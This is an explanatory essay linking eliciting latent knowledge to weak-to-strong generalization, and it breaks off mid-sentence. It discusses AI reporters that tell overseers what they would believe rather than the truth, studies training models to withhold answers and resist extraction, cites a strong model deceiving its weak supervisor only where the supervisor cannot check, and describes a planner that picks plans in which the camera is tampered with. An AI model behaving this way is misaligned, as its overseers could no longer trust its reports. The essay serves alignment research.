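# Weak-to-strong generalization as an average-case version of eliciting latent knowledge

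## What are eliciting latent knowledge and weak-to-strong generalization?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI safety about how to train a model to report what it knows, even when the people training it cannot tell a true answer from a false one. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works mainly on the theory of making AI systems safe. Weak-to-strong generalization is an experimental finding and now also a small research field. In December 2023, a team at OpenAI trained large language models on labels produced by much smaller ones and found that the large models usually became more accurate than the smaller ones.

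Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and weak-to-strong generalization address the same problem. Developers train AI systems largely by having people rate outputs and rewarding the model for those rated good. This works while people can judge the outputs. Once a model writes a million lines of intricate code, people start to give good ratings to whatever looks right to them, even if it is wrong. ELK is the theoretical version of the problem, and its goal is a training method that works however the model thinks. Weak-to-strong experiments measure how well particular methods work on particular models.

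### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues introduced ELK with the example of the SmartVault, an imaginary building that houses a diamond. The building has a camera and many actuators for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the camera feed but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system runs them.

That system is built around a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would record next. A planner runs many candidate sequences through the predictor and picks the one whose predicted footage people would rate most highly. Many of these sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow, but this doesn't seem to matter, because a person can still look at the predicted footage and see whether the diamond is there.

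The flaw is that a sequence of actions can earn a high rating for a bad reason. It might end with a convincing fake on the pedestal, or with a tampered camera that displays a diamond whatever is in the room. This can happen without malice, because the planner searches for footage that people will rate highly, and footage from a tampered camera can be rated as highly as any other. Christiano and colleagues thought extra cameras were a sensible precaution that would help up to a point. But a sufficiently sophisticated plan could defeat those too, and they disliked having to keep adding sensors to guard against the security system itself.

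If the predictor correctly forecasts that a camera rigged by a thief will still show a diamond, its computation must contain information about the rigging. That information is latent because it exists inside the model but not in the footage. Developers would extract it by attaching a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter answers "no" whenever the diamond is gone, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

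Christiano and colleagues did not claim to have a formal definition of what a model "knows", and used informal criteria instead. Some feature of the model's computation should track the fact in question, and that tracking should be part of the reason the model predicts well. The question should have an unambiguous answer, and the model should be able to predict how people use the words in it. The question of whether someone has stolen a diamond and left a fake in its place clearly meets these criteria. They set aside puzzles that don't, such as whether a chair is still the same chair after someone has replaced it piece by piece.

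On this narrow reading, a solution is a training method that takes about as much computation as training the original model, roughly preserves its performance, and yields answers that the model does not unambiguously "know" to be worse than some alternative. A method fails if it produces a dishonest reporter for even one plausible predictor, and ARC works by looking for such predictors.

Researchers have since also used the name ELK for getting information from models that withhold it on purpose. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) still called ELK a key problem in AI safety. To give other researchers a way to test elicitation methods, they trained models to withhold answers when the overseer seems not to know them and to resist extraction, while keeping the underlying ability. The SmartVault reporter can fail without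 withholding anything on purpose, by learning the wrong rule from honest labels.

### Two reporters with the same training score

The natural way to train a reporter is to start with easy questions. A weak AI operates the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens. They answer questions about it, and the reporter learns to match their answers. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly when asked about plans nobody can follow.

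To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues supposed that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow means that the probability of one variable depends on the value of another. Once some values are fixed, the rules of probability give the likely values of the rest. Given the earlier footage and the actions, the predictor infers the later footage through many intermediate variables, some as fine-grained as the voltage on a wire. The human uses a different net, with variables such as "where is the diamond?", and infers their values after seeing all the footage and the actions.

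The desired reporter is the direct translator, which converts the values the predictor has inferred for its own variables into values for the human's variables. Suppose the predictor has one variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with options like "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator searches the points for the diamond, sets the human's variable to the option that covers its location, and uses that value to answer the question. Real predictors will not have such convenient variables, and their concepts may not match human ones at all. When ARC announced the report, it described learning this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

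The unwanted reporter is the human simulator. It takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, applies the human's own reasoning to them, and reports what a person would conclude after watching the video. It therefore omits whatever the predictor had worked out about the tampering, unlike the direct translator, which reports what the human should believe.

Put the question "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" to both, and they answer like this:

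| What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and rigs the camera undetectably | A diamond | No | Yes |

People can correctly label the undisturbed diamond and the open theft, and both reporters answer those cases correctly. The reporters therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. They would answer differently about the undetectable theft, but a person labelling that video would write "yes". If the labellers sometimes make mistakes on the easy cases, the human simulator reproduces those mistakes and gets a lower loss than the honest reporter.

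Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was not obvious which of the two gradient descent would find. Gradient descent is the standard procedure that adjusts a model's parameters little by little to lower the loss. They did not argue that training would produce the human simulator, but the uncertainty was enough to rule out a method that has to work in every case.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) put their informal argument in mathematical form, with an example closer to everyday machine learning. A model learns to say whether snippets of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer, and every training label is right. The model could fit those labels equally well by reporting whether the code is correct or by reporting whether the engineer would call it correct. These two rules give different answers when the code has a flaw too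 subtle for the engineer to catch.

Their definition of honesty concerns what the model believes. If *Y* is the fact in question, an answer *y* is honest when, for every alternative *y′*,

Pr(*Y* = *y* | what the model observes) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y′* | what the model observes),

with both probabilities taken from the model's own picture of the world. An honest answer, in other words, is the model's best guess. What Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator gives the evaluator's best guess instead. It is the human simulator under a broader name, since the evaluator need not be a person.

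They proved that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn, then every model that is optimal for the training objective under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. They also proved that if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, any training method that is indifferent between models equally capable on the training data could still produce an evaluation simulator. The proofs assume that the model and the humans share one set of variables, so the problem arises even without the difficulty of translating between them.

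Real training is unlikely to be indifferent, though, because gradient descent on a large network already trained on much of the internet may well favor some solutions over others. Nobody can yet predict from theory which ones it will favor in a given case, but researchers can run the training and find out.

### Small models standing in for people

Testing this requires a model that knows more than its supervisor and a set of correct answers to check it against. When humans supervise a superhuman model, they don't have those answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) therefore replaces the human supervisor with a small model and the superhuman model with a large one. The researchers have the correct answers and use them to grade the results.

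The models in question are pretrained, meaning that they have learned to predict text from a huge body of writing but have had no training for any particular job. Finetuning is the further, much shorter training that fits them to a task. For each task the experiment has three steps:

1. Train the weak supervisor. The researchers finetune a small pretrained model on correct labels, then have it label examples it has not seen. For the language tasks they split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and used its predictions on the other.
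2. Train the strong student. They finetune a much larger pretrained model on the supervisor's labels, mistakes and all.
3. Find the strong ceiling. They finetune the same large model on correct labels, which gives an estimate of how well it can do the task when bad supervision is not holding it back.

Training rewards the student only for agreeing with its supervisor, but there is reason to hope it will do more than copy the supervisor, because the student is a large model that has probably already learned the relevant concept. It may be able to tell a sound inference from a faulty one before it sees any labels, in which case the labels only have to indicate which of its abilities the task calls for. In its announcement of the paper *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI used ELK's own vocabulary, writing that there was no need to teach strong models new tasks from scratch, only to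 "elicit their latent knowledge".

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

If a supervisor is right 60% of the time, its student reaches 70%, and the ceiling is 80%, the student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matched its supervisor would score 0, one that reached the ceiling would score 1, and one that did worse than its supervisor would have a negative score. Because PGR is relative to the possible gain, the same student would score only a third if the ceiling were 90%.

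### The first results, and what has happened since

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. Their first experiments used plain finetuning, with no technique to discourage the student from copying.

Weak-to-strong generalization worked best on language tasks. The team took 22 public datasets covering ethics, common sense, logical inference, sentiment and other subjects, and turned each into balanced yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score 50%. Even with very weak supervisors and far larger students, the median PGR across tasks was above 20%. Bigger students generally recovered more of the gap, and for the largest the median was often above 50%.

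Results were less encouraging on chess puzzles, where the model read the moves leading up to a puzzle and had to give the best next one. The PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. But for any given supervisor, larger students had a lower PGR, which is the opposite of what we need if we want to supervise models far more capable than us.

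The worst results came from reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. Plain finetuning usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size. Reward modelling is also the task closest to practice, since developers use reward models to train chatbots to give replies people like. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

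Still, students beat their supervisors in virtually every setting the team tried, and it is not obvious why. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would reproduce its supervisor exactly and score a PGR of zero. The actual students trained briefly on limited data and copied only some of their supervisors' errors.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported results in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* using the same three-part design with two small open Qwen models, a half-billion-parameter supervisor and a four-billion-parameter student. Their main task was again predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working as autonomous researchers, then reached 0.97 in five days for about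 $18,000.

It is less clear how far that carries over to other tasks and models. Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, two tasks they had not developed it on. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model, the improvement was half a percentage point, which was within the noise.

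The score of 0.97 is also partly due to conditions that a human overseer of a superhuman model would not have. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR score each time, and computing that score requires correct labels. They could also use the student's own judgements from before any finetuning. The result therefore shows how much an extensive search can get out of a strong model when its predictions are scored against correct labels. It is weaker evidence about what a weak supervisor's labels can elicit by themselves.

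The OpenAI team connected weak-to-strong generalization to ELK from the beginning. They summarised ELK as the problem of getting latent knowledge out of a superhuman model "even under worst case assumptions", and offered their own setting as "a general methodology for empirically studying problems like ELK and honesty". They also wrote that weak supervision might fail if the student learns to predict how its supervisor would have classified each example, and identified this as an instance of the failure that Christiano and colleagues had called the human simulator.

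## Is a student that copies its supervisor the same thing as a human simulator?

Human simulation and the copying of a weak model's labels are both cases of supervisor imitation, in which a model predicts the label its supervisor would give, errors included. The other parts of the two settings also line up, though some pairs match better than others:

| In ELK | In a weak-to-strong experiment | How well they match |
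|---|---|---|
| The predictor | The pretrained student | Closely: both learned about the world by making predictions |
| The reporter | The finetuned classifier | Loosely: finetuning leaves no separate part that answers questions |
| Human answers | Weak labels | Same role, different kinds of mistake |
| Direct translation | The student's own best judgement | Loosely: researchers estimate it with a ceiling model |
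| Human simulation | Predicting the supervisor's label | Exactly, if only the answers matter |

A pretrained language model is a predictor, although it predicts text rather than camera footage. Christiano and colleagues used a predictor because it was the cleanest case. They thought the problem statement would apply almost word for word to any system that had gained useful knowledge through training by gradient descent.

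In both settings, the supervisor also has the same evidence as the stronger model but is less able to interpret it. The owner of the SmartVault has the same footage and list of actions as the predictor, but can't work out what the actions will do. In chess, the small model is given the same position as the large one but interprets it less well.

The match is weaker for the reporter. ELK's reporter reads what the predictor has already computed, but finetuning changes weights throughout the student, so the network that answers the questions is no longer quite the one whose knowledge the researchers wanted to reach. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a frozen model's internal activations, is closer to what ELK describes. When Burns and colleagues trained such probes on correct labels, the probes averaged 72% on a subset of the language tasks, while finetuning on correct labels averaged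 82%. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the extra ten points came from knowledge the model already held in a form the probe couldn't read, or from something it learned during finetuning.

The same doubt applies to the strong ceiling, which Burns and colleagues described as intuitively "everything the strong model knows". A ceiling of 80% means the model gets 80% of questions right after training on correct answers, but it doesn't show which answers the model already knew. The ceiling also measures whether answers are true, while ELK is about what the model believes. Burns and colleagues drew this distinction when they defined honesty as reporting what one believes to be true, but accuracy can't capture it. A student that sincerely shares its supervisor's mistake gets the same score as one that knows better and repeats the mistake, though only the second has failed in ELK's sense.

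Another difference is that Christiano and colleagues defined the human simulator by how it reaches its answers, by running human reasoning on the footage, whereas supervisor imitation is defined by the answers alone. If a small model tends to mark long replies as good, a student can match it by checking length, without simulating anything. This matters little to the person relying on the answers, but it can make imitation easier to learn, because such a shortcut is much simpler than a model of someone's reasoning.

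### Is copying always bad?

In the Alignment Forum discussion of the OpenAI paper, one commenter doubted that imitation was the right thing to worry about. A superintelligent model that imitated people's existing preferences could sound like good news, the commenter wrote, since the alternative is a model that replaces them with preferences it considers more correct. The commenter agreed that there is a problem when people can't follow what the model is doing, but argued that people in that position would know they were pressing buttons more or less at random. They would presumably stop and try something else, such as telling the model in words what they want.

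Most of this objection doesn't apply to the SmartVault example. Whether the diamond is on the pedestal is a matter of fact, and an owner watching doctored footage labels the video "yes" with full confidence. The objection applies more to the reward-modelling experiments, where the "correct" label records which reply somebody preferred.

Another commenter imagined a student that makes two predictions, one of the supervisor's label and one of the truth. It might learn, for instance, that flattery raises a reply's rating without improving the reply. Such a student would contain both of ELK's reporters. But the weak labels can only check its label predictions, so something else would have to ensure that the other output was its view of the truth.

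### When the labels contain mistakes

Christiano and colleagues mostly considered labels with no mistakes. Both reporters fit such labels equally well, so only inductive bias, a training procedure's tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the data just as well, can determine which one training produces. When the labels contain predictable mistakes, the human simulator fits them better. In an appendix on data errors, they wrote that avoiding this requires, in some sense, "zero systematic error".

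They had several reasons for leaving the issue to an appendix. Ordinary training could produce a human simulator even from perfect data, so the method would need fixing anyway. And if someone found a method with a bias towards honesty, it would also tolerate a few mistakes. They called this the margin of error, and thought it hard to say how careful labellers need to be without knowing how large it is. For example, if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, the method could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000, because the training set would then probably contain no mistakes.

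They also thought there were promising ways to get errors that low:

- Developers could use a more forgiving loss, which penalizes an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is clearly better.
- A second AI could point out ways in which a person's judgement might be wrong, so that people leave the doubtful cases unlabelled.
- Developers could look for the few labels with an unusually large effect on how the reporter answers confusing questions, then recheck them or throw them out.

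However, Christiano and colleagues cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who expected this to be a problem for sufficiently powerful AI because the best possible predictor of the labels will always involve a model of the labeller.

Supervisors in weak-to-strong experiments routinely get a tenth or more of the labels wrong, which is well outside the margin that Christiano and colleagues had in mind. At that rate, the mistakes are too common for someone to pick out as outliers and recheck. The experiments therefore correspond to the appendix of the ELK report more than to its main text. In the case the main text describes, PGR would be usable only with a harder set of test questions, because a supervisor that makes no mistakes leaves no gap to recover. Burns and colleagues noted that researchers could also study easy-to-hard generalization, in which the supervisor labels only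 easy examples, and does so reliably. That version is closer to the problem in ELK's main text.

### How much an imitator gains

We can calculate the imitator's advantage in a simple case. Suppose a supervisor labels 10,000 yes-or-no questions and mislabels exactly the 10% that contain a double negative. For each question, the student's training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the supervisor's label, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

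An exact imitator has learned the rule about double negatives. It gives every label a probability of 1, so its loss is zero.

An honest reporter knows the right answer to every question. It can learn that the labels disagree with it a tenth of the time, but it treats the disagreements as noise. The best it can do is put 90% on the right answer each time, which gives an average loss per label of

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 nats.

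Over 10,000 labels the imitator is ahead by about 3,250 nats.

On new questions of the same kind, the imitator is right 90% of the time, the same as its supervisor, so its PGR is zero. The honest reporter is right every time. Training loss therefore ranks the two in the wrong order.

Bayes' rule shows what it would take for the honest reporter to win anyway. It starts with a prior, which is how plausible each rule is before any labels arrive, and updates it on how well each rule predicted the labels:

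ln(posterior odds of honesty) = ln(prior odds of honesty) − 0.325 × (number of labels).

For the honest rule to be as probable as the imitator after 10,000 labels, its prior probability would have to be higher by a factor of *e* to the power 3,250, a number with more than 1,400 digits. Priors over complicated rules can be this lopsided. Under one common prior, each extra bit needed to write a rule down halves its probability, so this factor corresponds to about 4,700 extra bits, or a little under 600 characters of ordinary text. "Answer wrongly if there is a double negative" is far shorter than that, so the imitator would still be much more probable than the honest rule.

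If the computation behind the supervisor's mistakes took a billion bits to describe, training would favor copying them exactly only after about two billion labels. With less data, the honest reporter would beat the exact copy, though it might still lose to a simpler approximation that reproduced the most obvious mistakes. Each label adds evidence for imitation without changing the prior.

All this depends on the mistakes being predictable. If the wrong labels fall on questions at random, there is no rule to learn. The imitator's best strategy is then also to put 90% on the right answer, and it gains nothing. Between these extremes, the gain per label is

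uncertainty about whether a label is wrong − the uncertainty that remains after reading the question.

For example, if half of the mistakes follow a rule and the other half are random, the imitator gains about 0.129 nats per label, or 1,290 nats in total.

Which of the supervisor's errors count as random depends on the student. A weak supervisor is a fixed network, so it normally gives the same answer to the same question, and every mistake it makes has some pattern behind it. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues also trained students on the supervisor's probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, which shows where the supervisor was unsure. A student with enough capability and data could in principle learn all of these patterns. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) describes the same danger in other settings, where a student that directly matches a biased teacher takes on the teacher's systematic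 errors.

### Why students still do better than their supervisors

Students usually outperform their supervisors in practice, so something must be limiting imitation. Burns and colleagues favored an explanation based on salience, meaning how easily light training or prompting can elicit a concept from a model. The concept behind a task may already be salient to a large model, while the mistakes of a particular small model are not.

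"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports an experiment in which a student was finetuned on weak labels and frozen, and a linear probe was then trained on its activations using correct labels. The probe's accuracy averaged 78%, compared with 72% for a probe on the original model, so training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to read from the student's activations.

The research group EleutherAI restated salience in Bayesian terms. The student starts with a stronger prior on the truth than on the weak model's rules of thumb, but the training data favor the rules of thumb. This fits a pattern Burns and colleagues saw in reward modelling. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, as one would expect if evidence for imitation slowly builds up against a fixed prior.

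EleutherAI also tried to improve the student by making it rely more on its prior, which should help if the prior is better than the data. A half-billion-parameter Qwen model supervised an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. In one experiment, the team had the trained student relabel its training set and trained a fresh copy on the new labels, for two rounds. In others, they fitted simple probes to the student's activations and used them to replace or filter the weak labels. The relabelling gave no consistent improvement, and the probes generally did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training. The team suggested that ordinary training may already elicit nearly everything these models know about the tasks. The results are also compatible with a prior that favors the truth on some tasks and something else on others.

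EleutherAI acknowledged that repeating the relabelling many times might lead the student to settle on whatever function was most salient to it, even if that function was unrelated to the original task. For a model trained on a huge amount of human writing, what people would say about a question could be just as salient as the correct answer.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the salience account for small two-layer networks. The strong model starts with rough information about where the relevant concept lies, and the weak model's outputs let it find the exact direction with relatively few examples. But the theorem assumes that the weak model is already close to correct, and the weak model's error limits the precision guaranteed for the student. The result therefore doesn't cover a supervisor with large, learnable errors,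 which is the case where training rewards imitation.

### Demski's puzzle

The alignment researcher Abram Demski (2025) asked why a strong model trained on a weak model's labels doesn't learn to imitate the weak model. On a simple Bayesian view, the strong model can represent every hypothesis that the weak model can, and more. With enough data, it should therefore find the hypothesis "these labels come from the weak model" and imitate that model.

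Demski answered that having more hypotheses isn't enough. Suppose a weak model is evenly split between two theories of a coin, that it always lands heads and that it always lands tails. If we sample flips from this model, choosing a theory afresh for each flip, we get a mix of heads and tails. A strong model might hold both theories and still lack the theory that the coin is fair, which it would need to imitate the mix. Demski compared this to emulating an old games console, which takes a far more powerful machine than the console.

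A commenter objected that the teacher in this example produces only all heads or all tails, so it was unfair to expect the student to have a hypothesis for a mixed sequence. Demski agreed that the example was badly chosen and offered another. Suppose 90% of a teacher's outputs are aligned, meaning that they do what its developers want, and 10% are misaligned. To copy the teacher, a student needs a hypothesis that mixes the two in those proportions. If its only hypotheses are "aligned" and "misaligned", it will choose "aligned", because that fits best. Demski added that this picture probably understates the role of gradient descent.

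The revised example is close to the random-error case above. If the misaligned outputs follow no pattern, learning the mixture does no harm in a student that chooses between two answers, because it always picks the one it considers more probable, which is the aligned one. But if a student that generates text by sampling learned the mixture exactly, a tenth of its outputs would be misaligned. Demski had raised a similar worry about a student learning from a textbook full of typos, who might treat the typos as noise and go on to make about as many. The missing hypothesis therefore matters most for models that generate text and for mistakes that follow a pattern.

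Demski drew on a related conclusion from *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang et al., 2024), that students improve on their supervisors when they can't fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) likewise describes a student as inheriting the errors it can represent and possibly filtering out the rest. On both accounts, a student's limitations can protect it from learning its supervisor's mistakes. Demski expected this protection to disappear as the gap between student and supervisor grew, since a strong enough student would eventually be able to model those mistakes. It could disappear sooner if the student's pretraining data contained a lot of the supervisor's output.

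Demski proposed limiting how much the weak labels can count as evidence. Each label would only shift the odds between hypotheses, and later labels would shift them less and less, so that their total influence stayed below a fixed cap. Giving every label a smaller but constant weight would delay imitation without preventing it. In the worked example, with a cap of 100 nats, a student whose prior favored honesty by more than 100 nats would stay honest however many labels it was trained on. Demski described the formal details as rushed and didn't think the idea offered any more hope of superhuman performance.

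A cap also doesn't help if the student's prior already favors imitation. Christiano and colleagues thought this could easily happen, because translating a predictor's alien concepts into human ones might take a more complicated reporter than simulating a person does. They also thought a predictor may need a good model of human behavior to make its predictions. A reporter could then reuse that model, which would make the human simulator even simpler.

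## What is given up by judging average results instead of searching for counterexamples?

Christiano and colleagues rule out a training method if it fails on one plausible predictor, however well it does on every other. They do not have to show that this predictor is likely. Researchers who run weak-to-strong experiments usually report an average, which a bad result may barely change.

### The builder and the breaker

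ARC's research takes the form of a game with two roles, a builder who proposes training methods and a breaker who looks for ways they could fail. A round goes as follows, with the simplest method for the SmartVault as the example:

1. The builder proposes a method: train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker describes a test case, including how the predictor works inside: the predictor and the human reason with different Bayes nets.
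3. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that case: translate from the predictor's net to the human's.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead: one that works out what a person would conclude from the footage.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's story is implausible, and can ask for more detail in the hope of exposing a contradiction.

Whoever loses the argument has to try again, the breaker with another test case or the builder with another method. Christiano and colleagues hoped to find a method that looked sound on paper and was ready for practical tests. Failing that, they hoped to find a test case on which every method they could think of failed, and which made them doubt that ELK was possible.

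Asking for more detail does sometimes rule out a story. In *My research methodology*, an essay about the same approach, Christiano (2021) considered an AI that makes all its predictions by simulating the world atom by atom. This is impossible because the computer running the simulation is part of the world it would have to simulate. But the difficulty remained in a modified story, where the AI reasons about some things in rough, high-level terms and still uses a model more low-level or more alien than ours.

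A plausible story does not have to be probable. Nobody expects a real neural network to be a Bayes net, but a predictor that works this way is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, so a method has to handle it. Christiano and colleagues left out some silly cases, such as a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana". They thought realistic regularization, which pushes training towards simpler solutions, would prevent those.

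In *My research methodology*, Christiano argued that these test cases can teach us about real models even if they are unrealistic. His reason was that a technique that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to work on complex reasoning, since no proposed technique seemed to depend on the model being complicated. A bigger, messier model is more likely to contain some part that is easy to understand, but less likely to be easy to understand throughout.

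Christiano and colleagues thought that messiness might affect when a method starts to fail. In a deliberately oversimplified example, they imagined a method that works for Bayes nets of up to a billion parameters. It might work for a messy AI of up to a trillion, because most of those parameters wouldn't belong to a single model of the world. Such a method could pass every test on the models available when it was developed and still fail on later ones.

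### What counts as a failure

To win a round, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that the reporter's answer is unambiguously wrong, and that the model knows it is wrong. The best evidence for the last point is that the model correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while the reporter answers that the event did not happen.

Christiano and colleagues called the problem with these limits "narrow" ELK. It doesn't require an AI to explain concepts that people lack.

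"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" illustrates the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers with a man called Bob who has tiny machines in his brain. Alice asks Bob for a random number, and he says "7" because the machines nudged a neuron. If Alice then asks the AI why Bob chose 7, "randomness" is an acceptable answer, because people don't have a more detailed explanation of such choices. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris", people do have an explanation, which is that Bob knows the answer. If a machine has replaced the part of Bob's brain that would have remembered it, a reporter that says "Bob learned it in school" has failed, because that explanation is false.

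Christiano and colleagues thought there was a good chance that even narrow ELK would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If it ever becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can leave the harder questions about what they want to their future selves.

### Why aim at the worst case?

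Christiano and colleagues wanted methods that would work however large the models became and whatever they learned. Their main reason was that a method that works on human-level AI might stop working soon afterwards, especially if it relies on the AI being unable to outsmart people. There might be no clear warning until the danger was very close, and rapid progress would leave little time to develop an alternative.

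They also thought the harder goal might be easier to pursue in some ways. It's usually quicker to think of one story in which a method fails than to work out how the method behaves in practice. Researchers can use very simple test cases, because a method that works in every case has to work in those too, and they don't need to know what future AI will look like. In *My research methodology*, Christiano guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment method with no plausible story of serious failure. If the search failed, it would probably still turn up simple situations where failure seems unavoidable, which would be worth knowing.

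In practice, "every plausible predictor" means every one that people think of. Christiano didn't expect a proof of safety, only convincing arguments and some years of trying and failing to find a counterexample. So the game also tests a method on a limited sample of predictors, but unlike in an experiment, someone who wants the method to fail chooses the sample.

ARC's limit on extra computation rules out some solutions, such as using AI assistants to do enough science that people understand everything the predictor does. The limit exists because somebody will have a strong incentive to build the ordinary system if the honest one costs far more. Christiano expected that researchers would have to measure the extra computation by experiment. PGR doesn't include computation, so a weak-to-strong method could achieve a high score by using an enormous amount of it.

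### The two standards

Let *T* be a training method, *M* a predictor and *x* a question about a particular situation. The worst-case standard then asks for:

one *T* such that, for every plausible *M* and every *x*, the reporter does not give an answer that *M* unambiguously knows to be worse than another.

The average-case standard asks for:

a *T* with a high average, over the tasks and models tested, of the share of test questions answered correctly.

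The worst-case standard requires one method that works for every predictor, which is harder than finding some method for each predictor. Burns and colleagues' best results were of the easier kind: a different technique worked best for language tasks, chess and reward modelling, and none worked consistently in all three. They also needed correct answers to find out which technique was best for each.

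An average result can combine inputs, tasks and models, and each of these can hide a different kind of failure.

Accuracy is an average over test questions, so it doesn't show which ones the student got wrong. In a side experiment, Burns and colleagues finetuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles only. The models improved on the test set as a whole, but on hard puzzles they did about as well as before finetuning, or slightly worse. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2025) raises the more worrying possibility that a strong model could deceive its weak supervisor by behaving well in areas the supervisor knows about and badly in areas it doesn't. If the supervisor knew nothing about 2% of the test questions, the student could get every one of those wrong and still score 98%.

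For language tasks, Burns and colleagues reported the median performance gap recovered (PGR) over 22 datasets. The median is the midpoint between the 11th and 12th results in order, so the ten worst results could fall to any level without changing it. One technique, which encouraged the student to be confident in its own answers, raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but in some settings it helped little or made results worse. They also plotted all 22 datasets separately, so readers can check the worst ones.

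Burns and colleagues mostly reported results for each combination of supervisor and student size, which showed that larger students recovered less of the gap in chess. An average over all sizes would have hidden this. But all the language models had the same general architecture and pretraining data. They differed greatly in size but probably much less in how they represent the world, and differences in representation matter most for ELK.

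A mathematical proof doesn't necessarily meet the worst-case standard either. *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) proves that weak-to-strong generalization is possible by eliciting latent knowledge from pretrained models. It treats the problem as transferring a latent concept between models. The result applies where that description fits, but a solution to ELK would also have to work for predictors it doesn't fit.

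### What a planner does with rare mistakes

The difference between the standards matters most when a planner is searching for plans that score well. Suppose a reporter is right about 99.9% of plans, and the other 0.1% are exactly the plans in which tampering would fool a person. A planner that scores 10,000 plans will encounter about ten of these, and the chance that it encounters none is about 1 in 22,000.

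In each of the ten, the footage shows a safe diamond and the reporter confirms that it is there, so the plan gets the top rating. What happens next depends on how many honest plans also get the top rating. If the planner chooses at random among the plans tied for first place, the odds are:

| Honest plans tied for first place | Tampering plans tied for first place | Chance that the planner chooses tampering |
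|---|---|---|
| 990 | 10 | 1% |
| 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 100% |

Even the best of these is ten times the reporter's error rate. Few honest plans may work, because it's hard to protect a diamond from a skilled thief. Honest plans also may not look as good as tampering. In *My research methodology*, Christiano pointed out that a faked future can look much better than any real one. If so, the planner will choose tampering every time.

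Now suppose another reporter is also right 99.9% of the time, but its mistakes fall on plans at random. If ten of the 10,000 plans involve undetectable tampering, this reporter will miss one of them in only about 1% of searches. On average, it misses a thousandth as many tampering plans as before, with the same accuracy. But a miss becomes more likely as the search gets longer. Among a million plans, about 1,000 would involve tampering, and the reporter would miss one on average.

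Accuracy on a test set measures how often a reporter is right about plans drawn at random from the same source. A planner instead picks plans for their high scores, and a plan can score high because the reporter is wrong about it.

Burns and colleagues knew about this problem and listed it as future work. They did not train a chatbot to maximize the student's scores in their reward-modelling experiments, but suggested doing so to test whether a student with a high PGR would remain reliable under that optimization. Their broader plan for aligning superhuman models assumed that the elicited concepts would either be robust enough for such optimization or not need to be.

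One suggested alternative is to use the elicited knowledge as an oracle that people consult by hand. This would involve much less searching, and the oracle could be useful without being completely reliable. But it wouldn't help much if people only asked about plans that an AI had already selected for looking good.

### Is the average-case version just an easier problem?

In mathematics, a relaxation of a problem drops some of its requirements, so any solution to the original also solves the relaxed version. Calling weak-to-strong generalization an average-case version of ELK suggests that it is a relaxation of ELK. That description is an interpretation, and Burns and colleagues did not use the phrase.

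It is partly right, because weak-to-strong experiments drop the demand that a method work for every plausible predictor. But they also add something that the main text of the ELK report sets aside, which is mistakes in the labels:

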